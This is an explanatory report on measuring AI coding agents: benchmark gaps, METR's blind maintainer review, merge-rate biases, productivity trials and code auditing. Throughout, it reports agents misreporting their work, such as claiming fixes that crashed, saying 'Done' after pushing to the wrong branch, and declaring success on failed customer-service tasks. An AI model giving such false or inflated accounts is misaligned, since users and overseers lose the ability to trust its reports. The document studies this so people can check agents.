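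In another Django task, an agent using the model Devstral Small 2 introduced an error into a function that the test program needed in order to start. The program crashed before it reached either of the requested tests, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem.

Gao also gave two models records of finished checks and asked them to interpret the results. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but only 95 of the 128 requested responses stated the facts correctly and claimed no more than the evidence showed. The repair experiments used small models on tasks chosen to reveal particular faults, so they show how these errors happen but not how common they are.

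Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often a coding agent's passing checks fail to show that a bug is fixed. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, then repeated each check on the original, faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the bug was gone. For example, if a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, a test that checks only whether the output is text would pass both before and after the fix.

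Such tests are still useful for catching anything a patch breaks. But in 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent had only such tests. The patches from those runs may have been correct, but the passing tests were not evidence of that.

### Admissions of failure and claims of success

Wang, Qian and colleagues checked 61 final reports from two groups of tasks against the records. In 40 reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and nine of those claims (22.5%) were false according to the records. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. If both kinds of report were equally likely to be contradicted, the chance that all nine contradictions would be among the completion claims would be about 1.6%.

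Several of the nine involved the wrong version of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required files for both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. In another task, GPT-5.5 reported improvements it had made in the fourth round of work, but the benchmark kept the version from the third round because that one had the best practice score.

The result for admissions comes from a small sample. Even if 13% of such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty. The tasks were also so hard that nearly every product fell well short, so an agent that wrote "partly complete" was likely to be right. Admissions might be accurate less often on easy tasks, where agents usually succeed. An agent can also accurately admit one fault while leaving out others.

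Agents also overestimate how often their work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge patches written by the same model for 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The judges could read the code but not run it. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% passed. A rough correction using Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro raises that 35% to somewhere between 39% and 51%, which is still well below 73%.

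The models were confident about failed attempts much more often than they doubted successful ones. Across all three models and every way of asking, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Telling the judge to look for bugs lowered the share of confident estimates on failed attempts from 72% to 45%.

One plausible reason for the imbalance is that agents get much clearer signals about some failures than others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software and "almost always reported success", whether or not its solution was correct. Faulty code stopped with an error message, but a poor business decision produced no message. An agent that admits failure has often seen something go wrong, while one that claims success may only have seen no errors.

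The reliability of an agent's success claims also depends on how often it succeeds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that in customer-service tests of eight recent model families, agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs, or 36%. If they also claimed success in all 8,146 successful runs, only 7% of their success claims were false. On harder tasks, where agents fail more often, the same 36% rate would make success claims much less reliable.

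Advani also found that false claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in shop tasks, but 3% in phone support, where a simulated customer could check the result. The phone tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not explain the whole gap. Other models did poorly when asked to judge the outcome from the conversation, because confident closing messages made them more likely to believe that the agent had finished.

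### Checking a claim against the records

After reviewing 547 confirmed failures from GitHub and 185 research papers, Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, recommended tying agents' status reports to command logs, diffs and checks of the system's actual state. For the claim "all tests pass" about the empty-search bug, a reader could proceed as follows:

1. Find the test command in the harness's log and read its full output, including how many tests ran and how many it skipped. The agent's summary may leave out the line that matters.
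2. Check whether the agent edited any code after that command. If it did, the result applies to an older version.
3. Look in the diff for each change the agent named and for a test that searches for an empty term.
4. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests. Then run the new test on the old code, where it should fail.

The reader should also confirm that the checked code is the code being delivered. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." It had uploaded them to a branch that the pull request didn't use, so the pull request had not changed. The log contained a real test run and a real upload, and the user found the problem by looking at the pull request.

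Checking every sentence this carefully would use up much of the time the agent saved, so it makes sense to focus on the claims people rely on when deciding whether to merge or deploy the code. A wrong count of to-do items may do little harm, but a false claim that a security fix is running can leave a system exposed. Checking logs and diffs can also miss problems. In the database case, the diff would have shown the new startup calls exactly as the agent described them, and only a server restart revealed that the tables were still missing.

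## What project maintainers accept

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it fixes a bug, because they also care whether the code follows the project's conventions, reuses existing functions, comes with tests and documentation, and will be easy to change later. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review to see how many working patches don't meet these standards.

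### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI tools affect developers' speed, and had taken people who knew the projects an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR graded its work with hidden tests from the original human pull requests. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

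The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged without further work. Four of the 15 patches had passed all the tests for their task, but none of the four included adequate new tests. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one was missing part of the requested feature.

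One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and counts each visible character as one, even an emoji that the computer stores as several. The agent's function passed every test and did the same thing as the human-written one. But it was longer, ignored an existing function in the library that did part of the job, and included redundant checks on its inputs. The pull request also needed better tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time people had needed to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work was still useful.

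These repair times are rough guesses by people who do not maintain either project and who knew that an agent had written every patch. And although none of the 15 sampled patches was mergeable, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%.

### Maintainers review patches without knowing who wrote them

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

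The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 only to check whether any good patches had failed the tests. In the main analysis, it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the original fix. The maintainer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for requesting any changes, and estimated the patch's progress toward being mergeable. Several models had attempted the same bug, so METR spread their patches over separate rounds of review. It found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw a bug again.

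The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. METR could not hide authorship completely, because AI-written code often has a recognizable style and a maintainer might remember the human fix. Some maintainers refuse patches because they suspect AI wrote them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the reasons they give for closing such patches range from failed builds to "looks AI to me". But in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 people with experience of code review, AI authorship was not by itself a reason to reject a patch.

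### Why the study needed human patches

If maintainers accept only 34% of a model's patches, flaws in the patches may not explain all the rejections, because reviewers disagree with one another and a project's standards change. To measure this, METR mixed the model patches with 47 of the human patches that had originally fixed the same bugs. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

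METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets

34 / 68 = 50%,

which means that maintainers accept its patches half as often as they accept human patches that the project once merged.

The refused human patches were mostly close to acceptable. On average, reviewers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that personal judgment partly determines whether a nearly acceptable patch gets merged.

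The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its standard error is about 6.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Dividing a raw 34% by a baseline in that range gives anything from 62% down to 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that inconsistent reviewing only turns good patches away, when it may let some bad ones through. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and a share *b* of bad ones. If they accept a share *s* of all the patches they see, the share of good patches is

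*g* = (*s* − *b*)/(0.68 − *b*).

If *s* is 34% and *b* is 10%, *g* is about 41% instead of 50%. METR's adjustment therefore overestimates the models' performance if reviewers make both kinds of mistake.

### How large the gap was

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.2). Adjusting for the human baseline reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, while maintainers accepted a patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

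Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 58%, so about 42% of the passing AI patches fell short by the human standard. METR summarizes this as "roughly half". LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that before this adjustment, maintainers refused between half and two-thirds of the patches, depending on the model.

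Much of this gap could have come from maintainers objecting to trivial details, so METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly finished, and the rest from patches that needed more work.

METR also estimated how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before a model's success rate drops to 50%:

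| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by tests | Task length at 50% success, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

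The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. SWE-bench Verified records task lengths only in broad ranges, and most of its tasks are short, so METR had to extrapolate. METR also seems not to have adjusted these figures for the human baseline. Maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, so a 50% acceptance rate is a demanding standard.

### Why maintainers refused patches

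Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

How much better tests would narrow the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions depends on why maintainers reject patches. Better tests could catch a patch that doesn't solve the problem, but they would still pass one that solves it in clumsy code.

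The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do the job. Claude Opus 4 gained little in accepted patches over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It failed the tests less often, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code, so the acceptance rate doesn't reflect this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 but was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, a difference that test scores alone don't show.

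### Weak evidence that maintainers saw slower progress

METR also fitted trends in acceptance and test scores against the models' release dates. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. If the difference is real, test scores would overstate usefulness more for newer models than for older ones.

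The finding depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. GPT-5 came out late in the period and wrote code that maintainers disliked, so including it lowers the end of the maintainers' trend line. The size of the gap depends much less on GPT-5 and is 20.6 points without it.

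The trend also differed between projects. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores at Sphinx and pytest, but somewhat faster at scikit-learn, where the result was noisy. The gap between acceptance and test scores was 18.3 points at scikit-learn, 23.3 at Sphinx and 43.1 at pytest. One person judged every pytest patch, so it is impossible to separate the project's standards from that reviewer's.

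### One wrong rejection in 27, or 82 faulty tasks in 500

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 bugs. They found that the tests had rejected a patch worth merging for only one of the 27 bugs (3.7%). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported faults in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, or about 82 of the full 500. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed.

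The figures from METR and OpenAI do not necessarily conflict, because they count different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests or description would cause a capable programmer to fail, and it looked only at tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch that had failed the tests. A task can have an unfair test even when the agent's patch is also bad. METR's count also excludes patches that fix the reported bug, and that the tests therefore wrongly rejected, if the maintainer dislikes the code.

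A rough calculation shows how far this goes toward reconciling them. METR's models failed about 42% of tasks, which would be about 210 of the full 500. If all 82 faulty tasks were among those, 39% of failures would be on faulty tasks, and a random sample of 27 would contain ten or eleven. Now suppose that half of the patches for these tasks did what the bug report asked, and that maintainers would accept 40% of that half, as they did with patches that passed. The share of failed patches worth merging would be

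0.39 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 8%,

or about two in 27. A sample with one or none would then turn up more than a third of the time. The 50% is only a guess, but no implausible assumption is needed to get from OpenAI's figure to METR's.

METR's check also covered only 27 bugs. Even if these had been a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. They were not a random sample, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. The faults may also be spread unevenly across projects. OpenAI's examples of unfair tests come from pylint and SymPy, which METR did not cover.

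One of METR's two reasons for its assumption was that people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's audit weakens that reason because it found that many such tests remained after the screening, which OpenAI had organized.

The assumption makes the gap look somewhat too large. If the guesses above hold across the benchmark, correcting the assumption would add about 3.3 points to the raw acceptance rate and 4.8 to the adjusted one, reducing the gap from 24.2 points to about 19. If every patch for a faulty task fixed the reported bug, the gap would still be about 15 points.

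Those corrections estimate how far a published score overstates what maintainers would accept. Repairing the faulty tests would also raise the test score. If every patch for the 82 tasks then passed, the test score would rise by 16.4 points and adjusted acceptance by about 9.6, widening the gap to about 31 points. The comparison between patches that passed (40% accepted) and human patches (68%) is the safest result to take from the study, because it uses no failed patches and so avoids this problem.

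### First drafts from 2025

"Would not be merged" in METR's title means "would not be merged as submitted". Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while a human contributor is usually asked for changes and tries again. The human patches had already been through that process. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The short instruction that recovered most of the marks Claude Opus 5 lost on FrontierCode suggests that METR was right about some of them.

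Other conditions affected the results in different directions. METR removed leftover debugging files, told maintainers that the patches had passed the tests, and asked them not to insist on new tests, all of which helped the agents. Maintainers who recognized an old human fix may have judged it more leniently, which would have widened the gap. Continuous integration was not running on the old versions of the projects, so there were no automatic style checks to prompt tidying up, as there normally would be.

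The choice of projects is a more serious limit. Three well-established Python projects with strict standards are a poor guide to a private program that one person maintains. The bugs were also small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study.

The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and Epoch AI ran all five before the harness upgrade that raised its scores. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its informal research, listed no repeat of the study with later models. The size of the gap for current agents is therefore unknown.

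### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

The closest thing to a repetition comes from Cognition, which sells Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers set the conditions for a merge in advance. A patch that misses any of the conditions marked as blockers scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted conditions it meets.

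One task, from a C++ project, asked for a new function to print all warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the same place. A user would see no difference, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero although it worked.

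In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, so the model must have cleared every blocker in at least 51.8% of its attempts on the full set. These scores can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, because Cognition used different tasks and chose them to be difficult. They show that a model released well after Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote many patches that broke maintainers' rules.

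FrontierCode also uses a prediction of the maintainer's decision in place of the decision itself. It combines held-out tests with a list of criteria that maintainers wrote, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The tests and a language model do the grading, and no maintainer reads the finished patch. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the grades match a maintainer's decision on the same patch, or how human patches score. They report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks, but describe those errors as false acceptances in one place and as all grading errors in another. Outsiders can't resolve this because the tasks are private.

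*SWE-Gate* (2026) takes reviewers' demands from real code reviews, keeps those that a program can check, and tests for them separately. Each of its 303 tasks therefore gives one result for whether the patch works and another for whether it meets the reviewer's demands. This approach doesn't rely on a language model's opinion, but it is narrower because it leaves out everything in a review that nobody can write a test for.

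None of these studies covers whether anyone needs the change, a question maintainers face before they read any code. Every SWE-bench task starts from a bug that a project did fix. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, writes that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Many of those pull requests probably came from people who typed a short prompt and barely checked the result, so they are poor evidence of what the best agents can do with a clear task.

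Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, is more positive. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He says that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Neither man gives acceptance rates, so we can't tell from their accounts whether METR's gap has closed. A roughly right fix may pass the tests and still come back with a request for changes.

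## Evidence from code in daily use

METR chose the bugs its maintainers reviewed, just as benchmark builders choose their tasks. In daily work, people give agents jobs because they want the result. This evidence is more realistic, but evaluators don't control who uses the agent, which jobs it gets or who checks the code. Any of these can change the numbers as much as the agent's ability does.

### How much agent-written code people keep

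The most detailed public records are in SWE-chat, the collection of logged sessions that Yang and colleagues used to study false work reports. Developers of public projects install an open-source tool from Entire.io, which records their sessions with coding agents and links each one to the commits it led to (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). The collection was first released in April 2026 and had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects by September.

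The researchers measured how much agent-written code survives by replaying every edit in order, labeling the lines the agent had added, and checking which of those lines were in the commit. Of all the lines agents produced, 59.4% survived. Users deleted 29.8%, and agents replaced most of the rest, typically after the user objected. In the April release, only 44.3% survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures describe different groups of users and tools, because the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

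In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

The collection also leaves out some of the worst failures, because a session never reaches the public project if the developer throws away everything the agent wrote. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

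Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after it had finished on another 45.7%, about half in total. This total is not an error rate, because pushback includes both reports that something is broken and corrections in which the user adds a detail missing from the first request. Most sessions still went fairly well, with 87.5% rated 50 or higher. An agent that needs two corrections may still be useful, even though it would fail a benchmark that allows only one attempt.

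Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known security weaknesses without running it, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The overall rate was 0.13, so vibe-coded commits must have supplied less than 6% of the lines. If the other two groups included large copied libraries or generated files, which may trigger few warnings, the comparison makes agents look worse than they are.

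### Merge rates by agent and task

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset collected from GitHub in 2025, so they describe agents that are now at least a year old. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot.

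The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which opened 21,799 of the pull requests, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). The other four agents combined had a merge rate of about 51%.

Merge rates also varied widely by kind of task. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 79% of changes to continuous integration, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make programs faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with high merge rates for small, well-defined jobs and lower or less stable rates for work that requires a lot of context.

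An agent's merge rate can change with its mix of jobs, even if the agent stays the same. Projects merged 71% of Devin's documentation changes and 43% of its bug fixes. If four-fifths of its jobs were documentation and the rest were bug fixes, its overall rate would be about 65%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 49%.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people. Among requests that were no longer open, projects merged 76.8% of the agents' and 82.8% of 6,135 human ones. This six-point gap may understate the real difference, because the agents' changes were smaller and included more documentation, and small changes are easier to merge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which every agent's larger changes were less likely to be merged.

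A fairer comparison holds the author and the project constant, since maintainers may trust a familiar contributor more than a stranger. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues that did this for Claude Code. Projects still merged pull requests generated with Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote themselves.

### Why merge rates are biased

A merge rate counts only the patches that somebody submitted. Suppose agent A writes a good patch 40% of the time, and its users read every patch and throw away 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, they submit 40 good patches and 12 bad ones. Agent B writes a good patch 60% of the time, but its users submit everything. If projects merge 95% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, the results are:

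| | Good patches submitted | Bad patches submitted | Patches merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 12 | 41.6 | 80% |
| Agent B | 60 | 40 | 69 | 69% |

A worse agent can have a higher merge rate than a better one if its users do more of the checking. Product design can also skew the comparison. If one company's agent opens a pull request as soon as it starts work, its failures are public, while another company's agent may show the user the patch first, so that bad attempts never become pull requests.

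The person who asked for a patch may also merge it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The median Codex pull request was merged or closed in under an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. A merge with no recorded review is much weaker evidence than acceptance in METR's blind review, although someone may have read the patch carefully without leaving a comment.

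Rejections are ambiguous too. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected requests showed a clear failure by the agent. If the same share applied to the rejections among the 33,596 requests above, clear failures would make up about 8% of all requests. That is a minimum, because many rejections have no visible reason. The share was a third in a study of 717 closed requests cited by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026).

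### What happens after the merge

Studies that follow the code after a merge avoid some of these problems. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterward.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Alam and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues that agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the project. They detected these issues with tools that inspect code without running it. Rahman and Shihab found that developers change agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of the changes are corrections.

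The second result may be less bad for agents than it sounds. Suppose developers later change 20 of 100 agent-written functions, including 10 to fix faults, and 40 of 100 human-written functions, including 12 to fix faults. Corrections then make up 50% of the changes to the agents' code and 30% of the changes to the human code, even though the agents' code needed fewer corrections. A low number of corrections can also mislead, because faults go unnoticed in code that isn't used.

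### OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers

Companies that build coding agents can also study their employees' private work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

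| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

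OpenAI was measuring its own systems, and an AI system judged the results. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method as it stood in September. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the comparison between March and October, so some details may differ.

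Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose a classifier can label 70 of 100 tasks as successes or failures, and it labels 32 of those (46%) as successes. The success rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%, depending on the outcomes of the other 30.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. This effect could be large, because success rates in the last two rows of the table differ so much. If agents did only those two kinds of work and never improved, raising the share of monitoring from 30% to 70% would lift the overall success rate from 41% to 63%. The September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring, and growing delegation of longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes some of the effect of that second change.

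The 46% figure also measures more than coding, since watching a training run may involve writing no code. The 25% figure is more relevant to how well agents write software, though it covers one specialized kind of code.

OpenAI published some unfavorable results, including the low figure for serving code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the researchers it interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. In the September report, OpenAI disclosed that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the classifier's decisions.

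Giving outsiders access doesn't entirely solve this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check those conclusions.

### Trials that assign AI at random

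People tend to use AI where they expect it to help, so comparing their work with and without it is misleading. Researchers can avoid this by deciding at random when people may use it. METR did so in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach (2026) reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

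The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much time an agent saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

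Those are the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI. If those were the slowest tasks, leaving them out made working without AI look faster than it was. Other developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

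METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, used a different design. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

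With a fixed task, participants can't hold back the jobs they would hate to do by hand, and nobody has to work without AI. But the result only compares how people perform with two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either model makes them than working without AI. A single task with a clear numerical goal also may not be typical of programming.

### The speed of a person with a tool

None of these trials measures how well an agent works alone. A person who uses an agent has to describe the task, check the patch, and do the work by hand if the patch is no good. If the task takes time *T* by hand, describing and checking take time *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time with the agent is

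*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*.

The agent saves time on average only if *c*, the time a developer takes to describe a task and check the patch, is less than *pT*, where *p* is the agent's success rate and *T* is the time the task takes by hand. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and the developer does the task by hand when it fails. A developer who knows the project needs 40 minutes by hand and 25 to describe and check, so the task takes an average of 25 + 20 = 45 minutes with the agent, 5 minutes longer than by hand. A newcomer who needs 120 minutes by hand and 40 to describe and check would average 40 + 60 = 100 minutes with the same agent, saving 20 minutes.

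METR's 2025 result is therefore compatible with agents that could do a good share of the tasks. The developers knew their projects well, which made it harder for an agent to improve on their unaided speed. If the success rate rose to 75%, the first developer's average would fall to 35 minutes, and the agent would save time instead of adding it.

An agent can also save time without writing any code that people keep. In a quarter of the SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for tasks such as explaining existing code or finding bugs. A measure of surviving code does not count that benefit.

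Faster coding may not lead to much more finished work, either. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development work. If the share is 30%, an agent that doubles coding speed cuts the total time by 15%, and one that writes code instantly cuts it by 30%. Agents that also help with testing or planning could save more.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that measured finished work. The company gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those given access started 14% more projects that involved data, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. The offer also raised the share of researchers using AI for data analysis only modestly, to 42%, compared with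 35% in the control group.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who had not, but no such difference appeared between the randomized groups' papers. People who take up new tools early may already be more productive.

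## Methods for auditing AI-written code

Merge rates and time savings summarize many pieces of work, whereas an audit tests and analyzes the code of one program to help someone decide whether to rely on it. Auditors usually begin with checks that take minutes, such as building the program, because finding a failure early can prevent months of wasted work on a proof.

### Rebuilding the program and checking its tests

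An auditor can start by building the program from the delivered files on a clean machine and running its tests there. This catches missing files, unlisted libraries and anything the agent changed on its own machine but left out of the patch. The auditor needs build instructions and the exact version of every library. Jarmak ties each verdict to one version of the code, one version of the checker and one environment, because changing any of them can change the result.

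The code a system delivers may differ from the code that passed its checks. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* examines eleven systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust. One of them, FLOURINE, released 20 files as successes although its own logs recorded them as rejected, and six were defective.

A successful build is weak evidence that a program gives the right answers. *Kaizen* (2026) covers programs that models translated from one parallel-computing system to another. For one program, up to 100% of the translations compiled, but none was correct.

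The auditor then compares the tests with those that existed before the agent started. Warning signs include deleted or skipped tests, looser checks, and expected answers changed to match the new output. Running the old tests on the new code takes little extra work and catches much of this, although a person has to decide whether a changed test reflects a real change in the requirements. For example, the translation system His2Trans was evaluated on a text-handling library using 14 tests of its own instead of the project's. None of the 14 called the function that adds part of one text to another. The translated function ignored the requested length, so a request to add one character of "hello" added all five. The project's own test for that function fails on the translation.

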